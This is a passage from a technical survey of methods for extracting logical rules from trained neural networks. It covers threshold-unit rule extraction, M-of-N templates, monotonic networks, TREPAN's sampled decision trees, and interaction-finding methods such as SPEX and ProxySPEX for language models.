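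*Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks* (Mayer-Eichberger, 2006) describes a general method for networks of threshold units. For each unit, the method uses the worst-case test to find the smallest sets of input values that are enough to turn the unit on ("coalitions") and the smallest sets that are enough to keep it off ("oppositions"). It then starts at the output and replaces each hidden unit with its coalitions or oppositions until only the external inputs remain. Along the way, it deletes impossible combinations and any rule that a shorter one covers.

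His example has three inputs and four hidden units:

| Hidden unit | On if | Off if |
|---|---|---|
| a | x₃ is off, or x₁ and x₂ are both on | x₃ is on and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is off |
| b | x₃ is off | x₃ is on |
| c | at least one input is on | all three inputs are off |
| d | x₃ is on and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is off | x₃ is off, or x₁ and x₂ are both on |

The first output has weights of 2, 1, 5 and 3 from these units. The search tries large weights first and looks at only 8 of the 15 possible non-empty sets. It finds that the output is on if c and d are on, or if a, b and c are on. Joining the rules gives four rules for "on":

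- x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0
- x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0
- x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1
- x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1

Together they mean that the output is on unless all three inputs are equal. Every input is non-monotonic. For example, turning on x₁ turns the output on if the other two inputs are off, and turns it off if they are both on.

The second output is on only if b and c are both off. But b is off only if x₃ is on, and c is off only if x₃ and the other two inputs are off. The joined rules require x₃ to be both on and off, which proves that this output is never on.

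Mayer-Eichberger proves that the method is sound and complete for threshold networks with any number of layers and any weights, but it doesn't always return the shortest description. Three rules would have been enough for the first output: "x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0", "x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0" and "x₃ = 1, x₁ = 0".

The method can also be very slow, since the list for a single unit can grow exponentially with its number of inputs. Joining can lengthen the lists even when every unit is simple. Suppose an output is on only if all of its 20 hidden units are on, and each hidden unit is on if at least one of its own two inputs is on. Each hidden unit has two rules, but the network has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) rules, none of them redundant. Exponential running time is unavoidable in some cases unless co-NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, because an empty list proves that an output is always off, which is co-NP-complete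 to decide. Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger, in *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, nevertheless report good average running times for a published version of the method.

### Hidden units that are only partly on

Joining the units' rules is exact for threshold units, but Craven's objection about in-between activations applies to logistic ones. Suppose an output unit has a weight of 1 from each of two hidden units and is on if its total input is at least 1.5. If both hidden activations are 0.6, the total is 1.2 and the output is off. A method that rounds the activations to 1 gets a total of 2 and predicts that the output is on. It therefore returns a false rule for the network, even though it tested each unit's rules correctly.

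We can avoid this error by using the lowest activation that counts as "on". If that is 0.5, the sum might be as low as 1, so we can't conclude that the output is on. If we count a hidden unit as on only when its activation is at least 0.75, the sum is always at least 1.5 and the rule is sound. But the rules are then incomplete, because none covers an input that produces activations of 0.7 and 0.9, although their sum is 1.6 and the output is on.

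Mayer-Eichberger's method needs threshold units, and he writes that applying it in practice would first require research into how to translate logistic units into threshold units.

The errors can also build up from layer to layer. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), a survey of work that combines neural networks with logic, describes results from deep belief networks, which have many layers. Extracting rules from the first layer was fast and effective, but extracting them from higher layers reduced accuracy.

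Another option is to use a logic with truth values between 0 and 1. In Łukasiewicz logic, the value of "x and y" is x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, so two values of 0.6 give 0.2 instead of being rounded up to "true". *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) extracts formulas in this logic from networks whose units can represent it. If a unit with many inputs doesn't match a formula directly, the method tries to split it into a tree of units with two inputs each.

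The split isn't always exact. Take a unit that adds three inputs, subtracts 1 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. On binary inputs, it is on if at least two of the three inputs are on. One split gives "(x or y) and z", which is wrong when only x and y are on. Another gives "(x and y) or z", which is wrong when only z is on. The method chooses the split with the highest similarity score:

λ = e^(−mean absolute error)

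Here each of these splits is wrong by 1 on one of the eight binary settings, so the mean error is 0.125 and λ is about 0.88. A score of 1 means the two units agree on every setting tried, but any lower score describes only the average error. If the replacement were completely wrong on one setting in a thousand, λ would still be 0.999, but a rule covering that setting could be false.

### Ordering the inputs

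Splitting a network into single units creates the most joins. If each input to a larger part of the network always moves that part's output in the same direction, we can treat the part as a whole. Garcez and colleagues do this by defining a partial ordering on the network's input vectors, in which only some pairs of vectors can be compared. They use the ordering to skip vectors whose outputs they can infer from earlier runs.

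Ordering the input settings can reduce testing, as with the unit that is on when 3a + 2b − 2c − d is at least 2.5. The values that help turn it on are a on, b on, c off and d off. One setting ranks above another if it has all of the other's helpful values and at least one more. If the unit is on at one setting, it is also on at every setting above it, and if it is off, it is also off at every setting below it, so those settings don't need to be tested separately.

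| Settings tried | Runs | Output | Other settings decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| every helpful value except a | 1 | off | the 7 other settings without a |
| a and two other helpful values | 3 | on | all four helpful values |
| a and one other helpful value | 3 | off | a alone |

Seven runs decide all 16 settings. The three "on" settings in the second row also give the three shortest rules, because the unhelpful value in each one can be left free. The calculation uses only the outputs and the direction of each input, so it would also work for a multilayer network in which all the paths from each input have the same sign.

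For regular networks, the algorithm is sound and complete. It can treat such a network as a black box and use a second set of rules to simplify the result. It can't treat a non-regular network this way. In the exclusive-or network, for example, we can't infer from the network being on at (1, 0) whether it is on at (1, 1). But Garcez and colleagues show that non-regular networks always contain regular parts, so they apply the algorithm to these parts separately and combine the results.

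Garcez and colleagues state the drawback most clearly in an earlier technical report, from 1998, where they write that they can keep soundness for non-regular networks "although we have to drop completeness". Keeping soundness is safer for someone who wants to rely on a particular rule, but someone who assumes that the output is off wherever no rule applies could still be wrong.

Mayer-Eichberger disagrees about soundness, writing that the algorithm loses both properties on arbitrary networks, but he gives no proof or counterexample. Garcez and colleagues claim a proof of soundness for the general case in both the 1998 report and the 2001 article, so their account seems more reliable. d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2002), in *Knowledge Extraction from Trained Networks*, also describe the method as sound. The "nonmonotonic rules" they extract are non-monotonic only in the logical sense.

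In their experiments, on both standard examples and real applications, fidelity was very high, which suggests that the missing rules often matter little. Scale is a bigger obstacle. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* concludes that methods that search through combinations in this way can't handle the number of inputs and units in current networks. It describes attempts to limit the problem by building networks out of modules and extracting rules from each one, or by extracting rules from only some of the layers.

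### Rules for units that combine inputs unequally

The form of the rules also affects how well a method describes interacting inputs. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, start from M-of-N rules, which they call "n-of-m". For each rule they define a template, a pattern of weights that would make a unit follow the rule. They then choose the template closest to the unit's actual weights.

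Their inputs are −1 for "off" and +1 for "on". A template gives each of the m inputs a weight of +p or −p, depending on whether the rule requires it to be on or off. Every other weight is 0, and the bias is (1 + m − 2n)p. For a unit with bias b, the value of p that brings the template closest to the actual weights is:

p = (Σ|wᵢ| + (1 + m − 2n)b) / (m + (1 + m − 2n)²)

The sum covers the m inputs in the rule. A unit with 20 inputs has over 46 billion possible rules of this kind. But Alexander and Mozer show that for each n and m, only the inputs with the largest weights can give the closest template, and the sign of the bias rules out many choices of n. That leaves 110 templates to compare. This shortcut doesn't work with inputs of 0 and 1, and the method then needs many more templates.

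The closest template can still give a false rule. In the −1 and +1 coding, the unit from the last example has weights of 1.5, 1, −1 and −0.5 and a bias of −1.5. The closest template is "at least 3 of a on, b on, c off and d off", with p = 1.1. Under this rule, the unit should be on when a is off and the other three conditions hold. The original sum is then only 2, so the unit is off. Alexander and Mozer measure how well a template fits by dividing the squared distance between the two sets of weights by the squared length of the unit's own weights. The result here is about 10%, but no such percentage can show whether the rule is true, so one would need to apply the worst-case test to the rule afterwards.

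The problem is that a is compulsory and the other three conditions are interchangeable. Alexander and Mozer extend their templates to cover rules like this, which add a compulsory or alternative condition to an "at least n of m" condition. The extended rule "a is on, and at least 2 of b on, c off and d off" describes the unit exactly.

A version of exclusive-or with only one hidden unit illustrates the extension. The hidden unit, H, is on if both inputs are on. The output unit receives x₁ and x₂ directly as well as H, and it is on if at least one input is on and H is off. A simple "at least n of m" rule can't express this because it gives all its conditions equal importance, whereas here H must be off but either input can be on. The extension raises the number of templates for a unit with 20 inputs from 110 to 1,250, which is still manageable.

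The extracted rules classified every pattern correctly for both this network and an exclusive-or network with two hidden units. They were also correct on a problem where one input determines whether the other inputs appear unchanged or reversed at the outputs. In the second MONK's problem, an example is positive if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. One hidden unit detected at least two such attributes and the other detected at least three, so the combined rule was "at least 2, but not 3". The network and the rules both classified all 432 test examples correctly.

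In these problems the hidden units were close to fully on or off. Real data gave mixed results.

| Problem | Network's accuracy on test data | Rules' accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| US congressional votes | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The similar accuracies on the last two problems don't measure fidelity, or how often the rules agree with the network, though Alexander and Mozer take them as a sign that the rules capture much of what the networks compute. On the breast cancer data, the network was wrong in 4.2% of cases and the rules in 4.8%. If those were different cases, the two disagreed on 9% of the data. On promoters they must have disagreed on at least 6.6%. The promoter result was simple, however, with a single rule replacing the whole network, whereas Towell and Shavlik's more accurate M-of-N rules included several weighted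 counts.

### Approximating each unit in polynomial time

In *Extracting rules from trained neural networks*, Tsukimoto (2000) approximates each unit by a Boolean function, a logical formula with only true and false values. The method works for any network with monotonic activation functions, including multilayer and recurrent networks, regardless of how the network was trained.

The closest Boolean function to a logistic unit is 1 wherever the activation is at least 0.5 and 0 everywhere else. Calculating it directly requires trying every setting of the unit's inputs. Tsukimoto (1997), in *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks*, gives this exponential computation time as the reason for developing a polynomial algorithm. The worst-case test avoids trying every setting, because a set of conditions belongs in the formula if and only if the activation is at least 0.5 at the least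 favourable setting of the other inputs. If we also limit the number of conditions in each rule, the number of candidate rules grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

As with the KT algorithm, the limit can exclude important rules. With a limit of two conditions, we would find no rules for the four-input unit above and might conclude that it is never on, although it is on for 4 of its 16 settings. Even without a limit, replacing an activation of 0.6 with 1 causes the same error when we join the units.

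Approximation can still give a readable description of a network too large for exact extraction. Tsukimoto reports understandable and accurate results on voting and mushroom data. He also extends the method to continuous inputs, with rules that can express direct and inverse proportion, and applies it to measurements of iris flowers. But anyone relying on one of these rules would have to test it against the original network.

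### Dividing the inputs into regions

We can divide the network's input space, rather than the network itself, into regions where every input has a fixed direction. The worst-case test then works inside each region, using that region's own set of directions.

Take the formula x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₁x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The effect of each input reverses when the other one passes 2/3. Suppose we want to test the rule that the output is at least 0.55 whenever x₁ is at least 0.6. The two reversals divide the inputs that the rule covers into four regions:

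| x₁ | x₂ | Raising x₁ | Raising x₂ | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 | raises output | raises output | 0.60 at (0.6, 0) |
| 0.6 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | lowers output | raises output | 0.67 at (2/3, 2/3) |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 | raises output | lowers output | 0.67 at (2/3, 2/3) |
| 2/3 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | lowers output | lowers output | 0.50 at (1, 1) |

The last region contains a counterexample, so the rule is false. If we had labelled both inputs as positive everywhere, we would have tested only (0.6, 0) and accepted the rule. The four runs also prove the weaker rule that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x₁ is at least 0.6.

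We don't know the boundaries in a network in advance, but we can check a proposed region by bounding the slopes of the hidden units. In the smooth exclusive-or network, the effect of x₂ is 8 times the slope of h₁ minus 4 times the slope of h₂. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 1, the slope of h₁ is at most 0.0177 and the slope of h₂ is at least 0.105. The effect of x₂ is therefore at most 8 × 0.0177 − 4 × 0.105, or about −0.28, so increasing x₂ always lowers the output in that region.

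If x₁ = 0, the same calculation puts the effect of x₂ between −0.28 and 1.99, so it doesn't settle the direction. Dividing the range of x₂ helps. Between 0 and 0.5, the effect is at least 0.07, so x₂ always raises the output. Between 0.5 and 1, the effect has no fixed direction because it reverses when x₂ reaches about 0.9, so we would have to divide that range again. Verifiers also split input ranges, but here the goal is to find ranges where the effect has a fixed direction.

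Regions are most useful when reversals are rare. The parity function, which is on if an odd number of inputs are on, is the opposite extreme because changing any input reverses the effect of all the others. A region with a fixed direction for every input can therefore leave only one input free. With 20 binary inputs, there are 524,288 such regions, each containing two settings, so testing by region saves only half the work of trying every setting.

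### Training a network to be monotonic

Designers can avoid most of this work by choosing a network that is easier to analyse. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use the term "intrinsic" for methods that simplify a network's structure to make rule extraction more feasible. One such simplification is to make the network monotonic.

The simplest constraint is to allow no negative weights, which guarantees that a network with the usual activation functions is monotonic. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* points out that without this constraint, standard training methods may return a non-monotonic network even if a monotonic function fits every training example.

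Prohibiting negative weights can make a network less accurate even when the function it should learn is monotonic. The paper gives the example of √x for x between 0 and 1. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can only produce convex curves, and a convex curve never rises above the straight line between its endpoints. But at x = 0.25, √x is 0.25 above the line between its own endpoints. The network's error must therefore reach at least 0.125 somewhere, however large the network is.

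Threshold units don't have this problem, but they may need more layers. Suppose a network should output 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). These three examples fit a monotonic function, because neither of the first two points is at least as high as (1, 1) in both inputs. Now consider a network with one layer of threshold units and an output that adds up their activations, with no negative weights:

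1. Take any hidden unit that is on at (1, 1). Its two weights add up to at least its threshold.
2. Twice the larger weight is at least as much as the sum of both weights.
3. The unit is therefore also on at (2, 0) if its first weight is larger, or at (0, 2) if its second weight is larger.
4. So the outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) must add up to at least the output at (1, 1), which is 1.
5. At least one of them is 0.5 or more, although both should be 0.

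Another layer solves this example. One unit can turn on when x₁ is at least 1, a second when x₂ is at least 1, and a third when both are on. More generally, *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* proves that a monotonic network with four layers can fit any monotonic dataset, using a number of units roughly proportional to the number of examples times the number of inputs. For some datasets, the monotonic network's first layer needs a unit for every example, while an unrestricted deep network needs only a number of units proportional to the square root of the number of examples. For some monotonic functions, the monotonic network's size has to grow faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs, while an unrestricted network's size grows only polynomially.

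Sartor and colleagues (2025) avoid the convexity problem with ReLU units by using only non-positive weights in their networks. But any monotonic network loses accuracy if the task itself isn't monotonic. On exclusive-or, for example, it can get at most three of the four cases right.

A designer can reduce this loss by requiring monotonicity only for some inputs, which still makes rules much easier to test. Suppose a network has 100 binary inputs, is monotonic in 95 of them and has no restrictions on the other 5. Testing even a rule that leaves every input free then takes only 32 runs, one for each setting of the 5 unrestricted inputs, with the other 95 at their least favourable values. Trying every setting of all 100 inputs would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ runs.

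The designer can also keep weights of both signs and train the network with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction. The penalty applies only at the points where the training program calculates it, so the network may still be non-monotonic elsewhere. A verification method like the one in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* can check the whole input space after training. If the check fails, the designer can increase the penalty and train again, or add the counterexample to the training data. Correcting one counterexample doesn't rule out others, so only a successful check guarantees that the network is monotonic. Such a network may be smaller or more accurate than one without negative weights, but certifying it requires solving a co-NP-complete problem. The network has to pass the check only once, and the designer can then use the worst-case test for every rule.

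None of these methods makes an existing network monotonic without changing what it computes. If we remove the negative weight from the exclusive-or network, its output is on whenever at least one input is on. The new network is easy to test, but it gives a different answer at (1, 1). We could train a monotonic network to imitate an existing one. The worst-case test would then prove rules about the imitation, but those rules might be false for the original where the two networks disagree.

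## What can sampling and queries find when proof is too expensive?

Proving one rule about a large network can take hours, but running the network once usually takes a fraction of a second. Each run shows what the network does on one input, so any counterexample found this way is genuine. The difficulty is choosing which inputs to run.

The pedagogical approach, which goes back to Craven and Shavlik's 1994 paper, treats rule extraction as a learning problem. A program that learns to diagnose patients has only the examples doctors have collected, but a program that learns to imitate a network can generate its own inputs and run the network to label them. Each run is called a query, and the program can make as many as time allows.

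Craven lists the 1994 paper among several that found that rules made only of "and" conditions often give very long, hard-to-understand descriptions of a network. The next program he and Shavlik wrote, TREPAN, produces a decision tree instead. A decision tree starts with one test on the inputs, and each result determines the next test, until the path ends at a leaf that names a class. Each path is a rule, with its tests as the precondition and the leaf's class as the conclusion.

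### How TREPAN builds a tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their original labels with its outputs.
2. Pick the leaf where another test could do most to improve fidelity.
3. Draw extra inputs that would reach that leaf, and run the network on them, until there are at least 1,000 examples.
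4. Find the single-input test that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N test.
5. Split the leaf with this test, and check whether each new leaf needs splitting again.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree has 15 tests.

Step 2 multiplies the share of inputs that reach a leaf by the share of those inputs that the tree gets wrong. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04, and one that receives 5% with 50% fidelity scores 0.025, so TREPAN splits the first leaf before the second.

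Ordinary tree learners run out of data as the tree grows, and step 3 addresses this. With 303 patients, four levels of even splits leave about 19 patients at each leaf, which is too few to choose a good test. TREPAN instead generates new cases that satisfy all the tests on the path to the leaf. By default, it draws each input's value separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data. This ignores relationships between inputs, so a generated patient could be both male and pregnant. To reduce this problem, Craven re-estimates the frequencies at lower leaves from the training examples that reach them, when a statistical test shows that they differ significantly from the earlier estimates.

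Drawing an input that satisfies every test on a path can itself be hard. If several "at least M of N" tests on one path shared inputs, finding values that satisfy them all could require solving a difficult satisfiability problem, like those that make exact rule testing slow. TREPAN avoids this by limiting how often such tests on the same path can reuse an input.

In step 4, TREPAN improves a test by adding one condition at a time. It can keep M the same, which makes the test easier to satisfy, or raise M by one. For example, "at least 2 of a and b" can become "at least 2 of a, b and c" or "at least 3 of a, b and c".

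TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. This standard is statistical, so the leaf's rule can have counterexamples. If the tree reaches its size limit first, some leaves may not meet the standard. But the limit lets the user trade fidelity for a shorter description. Craven says none of the earlier methods he reviewed allowed this in a controlled way.

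Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a program that learns a decision tree directly from the training data.

| Problem | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Tests in tree (TREPAN) | Tests in tree (C4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
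| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were smaller and more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, although the difference in accuracy on promoters was not statistically significant. The size comparison slightly favors TREPAN, because one M-of-N test can contain several conditions. Its promoter trees contained about twice as many conditions as C4.5's.

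The trees summarize the networks well but not exactly. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on about one test example in seven.

### Why a greedy search misses exclusive-or

TREPAN looks for the best single input first, which fails on exclusive-or. Each input has an average effect of zero, as the flat partial dependence plot showed, so a test on either one doesn't separate the classes. A test on x₂ would separate them perfectly after a split on x₁, but a greedy search selects splits by their immediate gain, and the split on x₁ has none.

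Suppose there are 18 other inputs that have no effect. All 20 inputs then look equally useless, and random variation in the sample determines which one the search picks first, so it has only about a 1 in 10 chance of starting with x₁ or x₂. Extra queries don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of an average effect that is zero.

M-of-N tests help if the search happens to start with a relevant input. Starting from x₁, TREPAN can try "at least 1 of x₁ and x₂". When this test fails, both inputs are off and so is the network. When it succeeds, the network is on in two of the three remaining cases. The test therefore partly separates the classes, and tests on single inputs can complete the separation.

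If the search starts with an irrelevant input, adding x₁ or x₂ alone gives no improvement, because the search would need to add both. Three-input exclusive-or, which is on if an odd number of inputs are on, causes the same problem. Knowing any two of its inputs doesn't help predict the output, so a search that adds one condition at a time has no basis for choosing the second input, even if it starts with a relevant one. M-of-N tests let the search look one step further ahead, but it can still miss interactions among more inputs.

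### How many samples does it take to find a counterexample?

Even if a search finds a plausible rule, random queries may not reveal that it is false. If the rule fails on a fraction p of the inputs that meet its precondition, the probability that n independent samples all miss the failures is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a rule leaves ten binary inputs free and fails at only one of their 1,024 settings. A test with 1,000 random samples would miss the counterexample with probability (1 − 1/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38%. If the network were monotonic and we knew the direction of each input, the worst-case test would find the counterexample in one run.

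If a rule fails on a fraction p of the settings of its free inputs, we need about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. In this example, that is 3,072 samples, three times as many as we would need to try every setting once. Sampling is more useful when failures are common. If a rule fails on 1% of settings, about 300 samples are enough, however many inputs the rule leaves free.

By the same formula, if 1,000 samples contain no counterexample, we can be 95% confident that the rule fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs. But this only applies to a rule chosen before the sampling. If a search tests 1,000 false rules that each fail on 1 input in 1,024, using 1,000 fresh samples for each rule, about 376 of them will pass.

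All these figures depend on how we draw the samples. In the ten-input example, suppose the rule fails only when all ten free inputs are on. If each input is on half the time, p is 1/1,024. If each is on only 10% of the time, as it might be in real data, p is one in ten billion and we would need about 30 billion samples. Craven notes that sampling all inputs equally suits someone who wants a description that is equally reliable everywhere. He chose to sample from the distribution of the data because a short tree often can't match the network everywhere, and it should do best on the inputs that are most likely to occur. This is reasonable for a summary, but rare inputs may matter most in a safety check.

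Anchor, the sampling program that Marques-Silva and colleagues compared with their own, also offers a statistical guarantee. It looks for a rule with high precision, meaning that the network gives the same prediction for a large share of the sampled inputs that meet the rule's precondition. If the required precision is 95%, a rule that fails on 4% of those inputs is acceptable. Many of the Anchor rules that Marques-Silva and colleagues refuted may therefore have met Anchor's standard. Someone who reads "if A and B, then C" without the precision figure could easily assume that the rule has no exceptions.

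### Measuring an interaction

Instead of looking for rules one condition at a time, we can measure interactions directly. Let zᵢ be +1 if input i is on and −1 if it is off. Any function of two such inputs can then take the form:

f = c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₁₂z₁z₂

This is the Walsh expansion, also called the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function. With more inputs, it has one term for every subset of the inputs. To calculate a term's coefficient, we multiply f by the product of the inputs in its subset and average the result over all input settings. The table gives the coefficients for two logical functions and for the smooth exclusive-or network from earlier. For the network, we take f to be h₁ − h₂ before the final threshold.

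| Function | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On if both inputs are on | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| On if exactly one input is on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Smooth exclusive-or network | 0.465 | 0.026 | 0.026 | −0.398 |

Exclusive-or has no single-input terms, so a search that scores one input at a time finds nothing. In the smooth network, the interaction between the inputs accounts for about 99% of the variation in the output.

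The coefficients also show whether an input's effect can reverse. Turning on x₁ changes f by 2(c₁ + c₁₂z₂), which can have either sign only if c₁₂ is larger than c₁ in absolute value. In the smooth network, turning on x₁ raises f by 0.85 if x₂ is off and lowers it by 0.74 if x₂ is on. In the function that requires both inputs to be on, the two coefficients are equal, so the effect can be zero but cannot reverse.

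With more inputs, x₁ is certain to be monotonic if the absolute value of c₁ is at least the sum of the absolute values of all the other coefficients involving x₁. But a network with 20 inputs has 524,287 of those other coefficients, and calculating even one exactly means running the network on all 1,048,576 input settings. The expansion is practical for large networks only if few terms matter and we can find them without calculating the rest.

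A method that looks for a few large coefficients would miss a rare counterexample, just as a random sample might. An exception at one of 1,024 settings changes each of the 1,024 coefficients by only 1/1,024.

### Searching for interactions among a thousand words

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) look for large interactions in the output of a language model. They treat each word or sentence of a single text as an input that they can keep or replace with a placeholder (a mask). The output is a number, such as the model's score for a positive review or a measure of how likely it is to give its original answer.

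One example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although each sounds negative on its own. SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction between the two words.

Among 100 inputs there are about 75 million possible interactions of exactly five inputs, so listing them all is impractical. SPEX uses masks with a mathematical structure that reveals the large ones:

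1. Run the model on a structured set of masks that divides all the coefficients among 256 groups and gives the total for each group. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain only one.
2. To identify the inputs behind that coefficient, switch a chosen set of inputs in every mask, restoring those that were missing and masking those that were present. The coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the interaction's inputs.
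3. Repeat this with other sets until the pattern of sign changes identifies the interaction.
4. Subtract the coefficient from the totals, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its group, and continue.

Switching one input at a time would take 1,000 rounds for a text of 1,000 words. SPEX needs only 55 rounds because it switches sets of inputs taken from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy connections. It runs this process on three different groupings, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, where the 56 counts the original masks and their 55 switched versions. This is enough for texts of up to 1,992 words. Kang and colleagues chose settings suited to interactions of up to about five inputs.

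They measure how well the resulting formula predicts the model's output on 10,000 random masks. Their measure, faithfulness, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average output. Unlike fidelity, which measures how often two classifications agree, faithfulness measures the size of the errors. The table compares SPEX with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that give each input a single score.

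| Task | Length of text | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Judging film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Judging film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Reasoning about a paragraph (DROP) | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Combining facts from articles (HotpotQA) | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
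| Combining facts from articles (HotpotQA) | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP scores very low partly because it is designed to divide credit for the output on the full text, not to predict outputs on masked texts. LIME is a fairer comparison, and SPEX's advantage over it ranges from small to large. On short texts, methods that list every interaction up to a fixed size can do as well as SPEX. On HotpotQA texts of 16 to 31 sentences, one such method, which included all three-way interactions, scored 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

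For the longest reviews, SPEX's formula had only about 82 terms on average. But its faithfulness of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variation unexplained, so a rule that holds for the formula may not hold for the model. The random masks also remove about half the words. Nearly every test text made from a 1,000-word review has between 450 and 550 words left, so we can learn little from the score about changes to one or two words of the full review.

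*SPEX* also tests whether the interactions match human judgement. HotpotQA labels the sentences people need to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other methods that measure interactions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that this is weak evidence, because the labels list sentences without showing how they combine. A model could also reach the right answer in a different way from a person.

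Other work supports the assumption that a few interactions dominate. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce language models' outputs on masked inputs with little error. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when this assumption is false.

### Using trees to find interactions with fewer runs

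Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by about a factor of ten. It runs the model on random masks, trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and calculates the trees' Walsh coefficients instead of the model's. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the full set of trees in faithfulness. For a text with 100 inputs, the paper's experiments would use about 1,300 to 5,300 runs.

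The method relies on large interactions usually appearing together with smaller ones among the same inputs. To check this, Butler and colleagues took the largest interactions that SPEX had found, removed one input at a time from each, and looked for the resulting smaller interaction in the same list. They found it more than 80% of the time, both for film reviews and for matching images with captions. This is encouraging, but the check used only 20 samples and relatively small models.

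Where large interactions occur without smaller ones, ProxySPEX's trees have the same problem with exclusive-or as TREPAN. Butler and colleagues tested an artificial function made of ten five-way interactions with no smaller terms, and the trees did badly. SPEX is designed to look for each product directly, so it doesn't require the smaller terms. ProxySPEX saves runs, but the interactions it is most likely to miss are those whose inputs show no effect individually.

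ProxySPEX returns the interactions of its trees even where the trees are wrong. ProxySHAP, the method Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) present in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, can estimate the interactions in the remaining error and add them back. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and can handle more than 1,000 inputs.

However, the correction is itself estimated from samples, and it can make the result worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For larger problems, the number of runs should be much greater than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the largest interaction. With 1,000 inputs, that means far more than 1,000 runs for pairs and far more than a million for triples, so users often have to accept the trees' errors on long texts.

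Some questions can be answered without measuring interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding the attention heads that a model needs for mathematics. Attention heads are components that combine information from different parts of a text, and the method scores each one separately. With 300 runs over all 1,024 heads, it did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs over 96 heads. But ProxySPEX normally uses 5,000 runs for this kind of search, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods perform at their best.

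### Using interactions to choose a query

An approximate formula can also help find counterexamples. Butler and colleagues use theirs, produced by a method called ProxySPEX, to predict which inputs would change the output most if removed together. Because the formula has few terms, an optimisation program can search all the combinations without running the language model. They then run the model without the chosen inputs to test the prediction. Removing the inputs that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by a method that scores each input separately.

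This method resembles the worst-case test, but it accounts for interactions between inputs instead of assuming that each input always pushes the output in the same direction. Suppose that, under a rule, a review will be classified as positive as long as ten particular words remain. We can use the formula to choose which of the other words to remove, then run the model once on the result. If the classification changes, the rule is false, even if the formula is inaccurate. If it doesn't change, the rule may still be false, because the formula may have missed a combination of removals that would change it.

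## How do interacting inputs appear in rules extracted from transformers?

SPEX and ProxySPEX find interactions by running a language model thousands of times on masked versions of one text. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead search the model's weights for rules meant to apply to any text.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each one. Two kinds of layer update the hidden states. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are small networks with a hidden layer that process each token separately. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each contains several attention heads that work in parallel.

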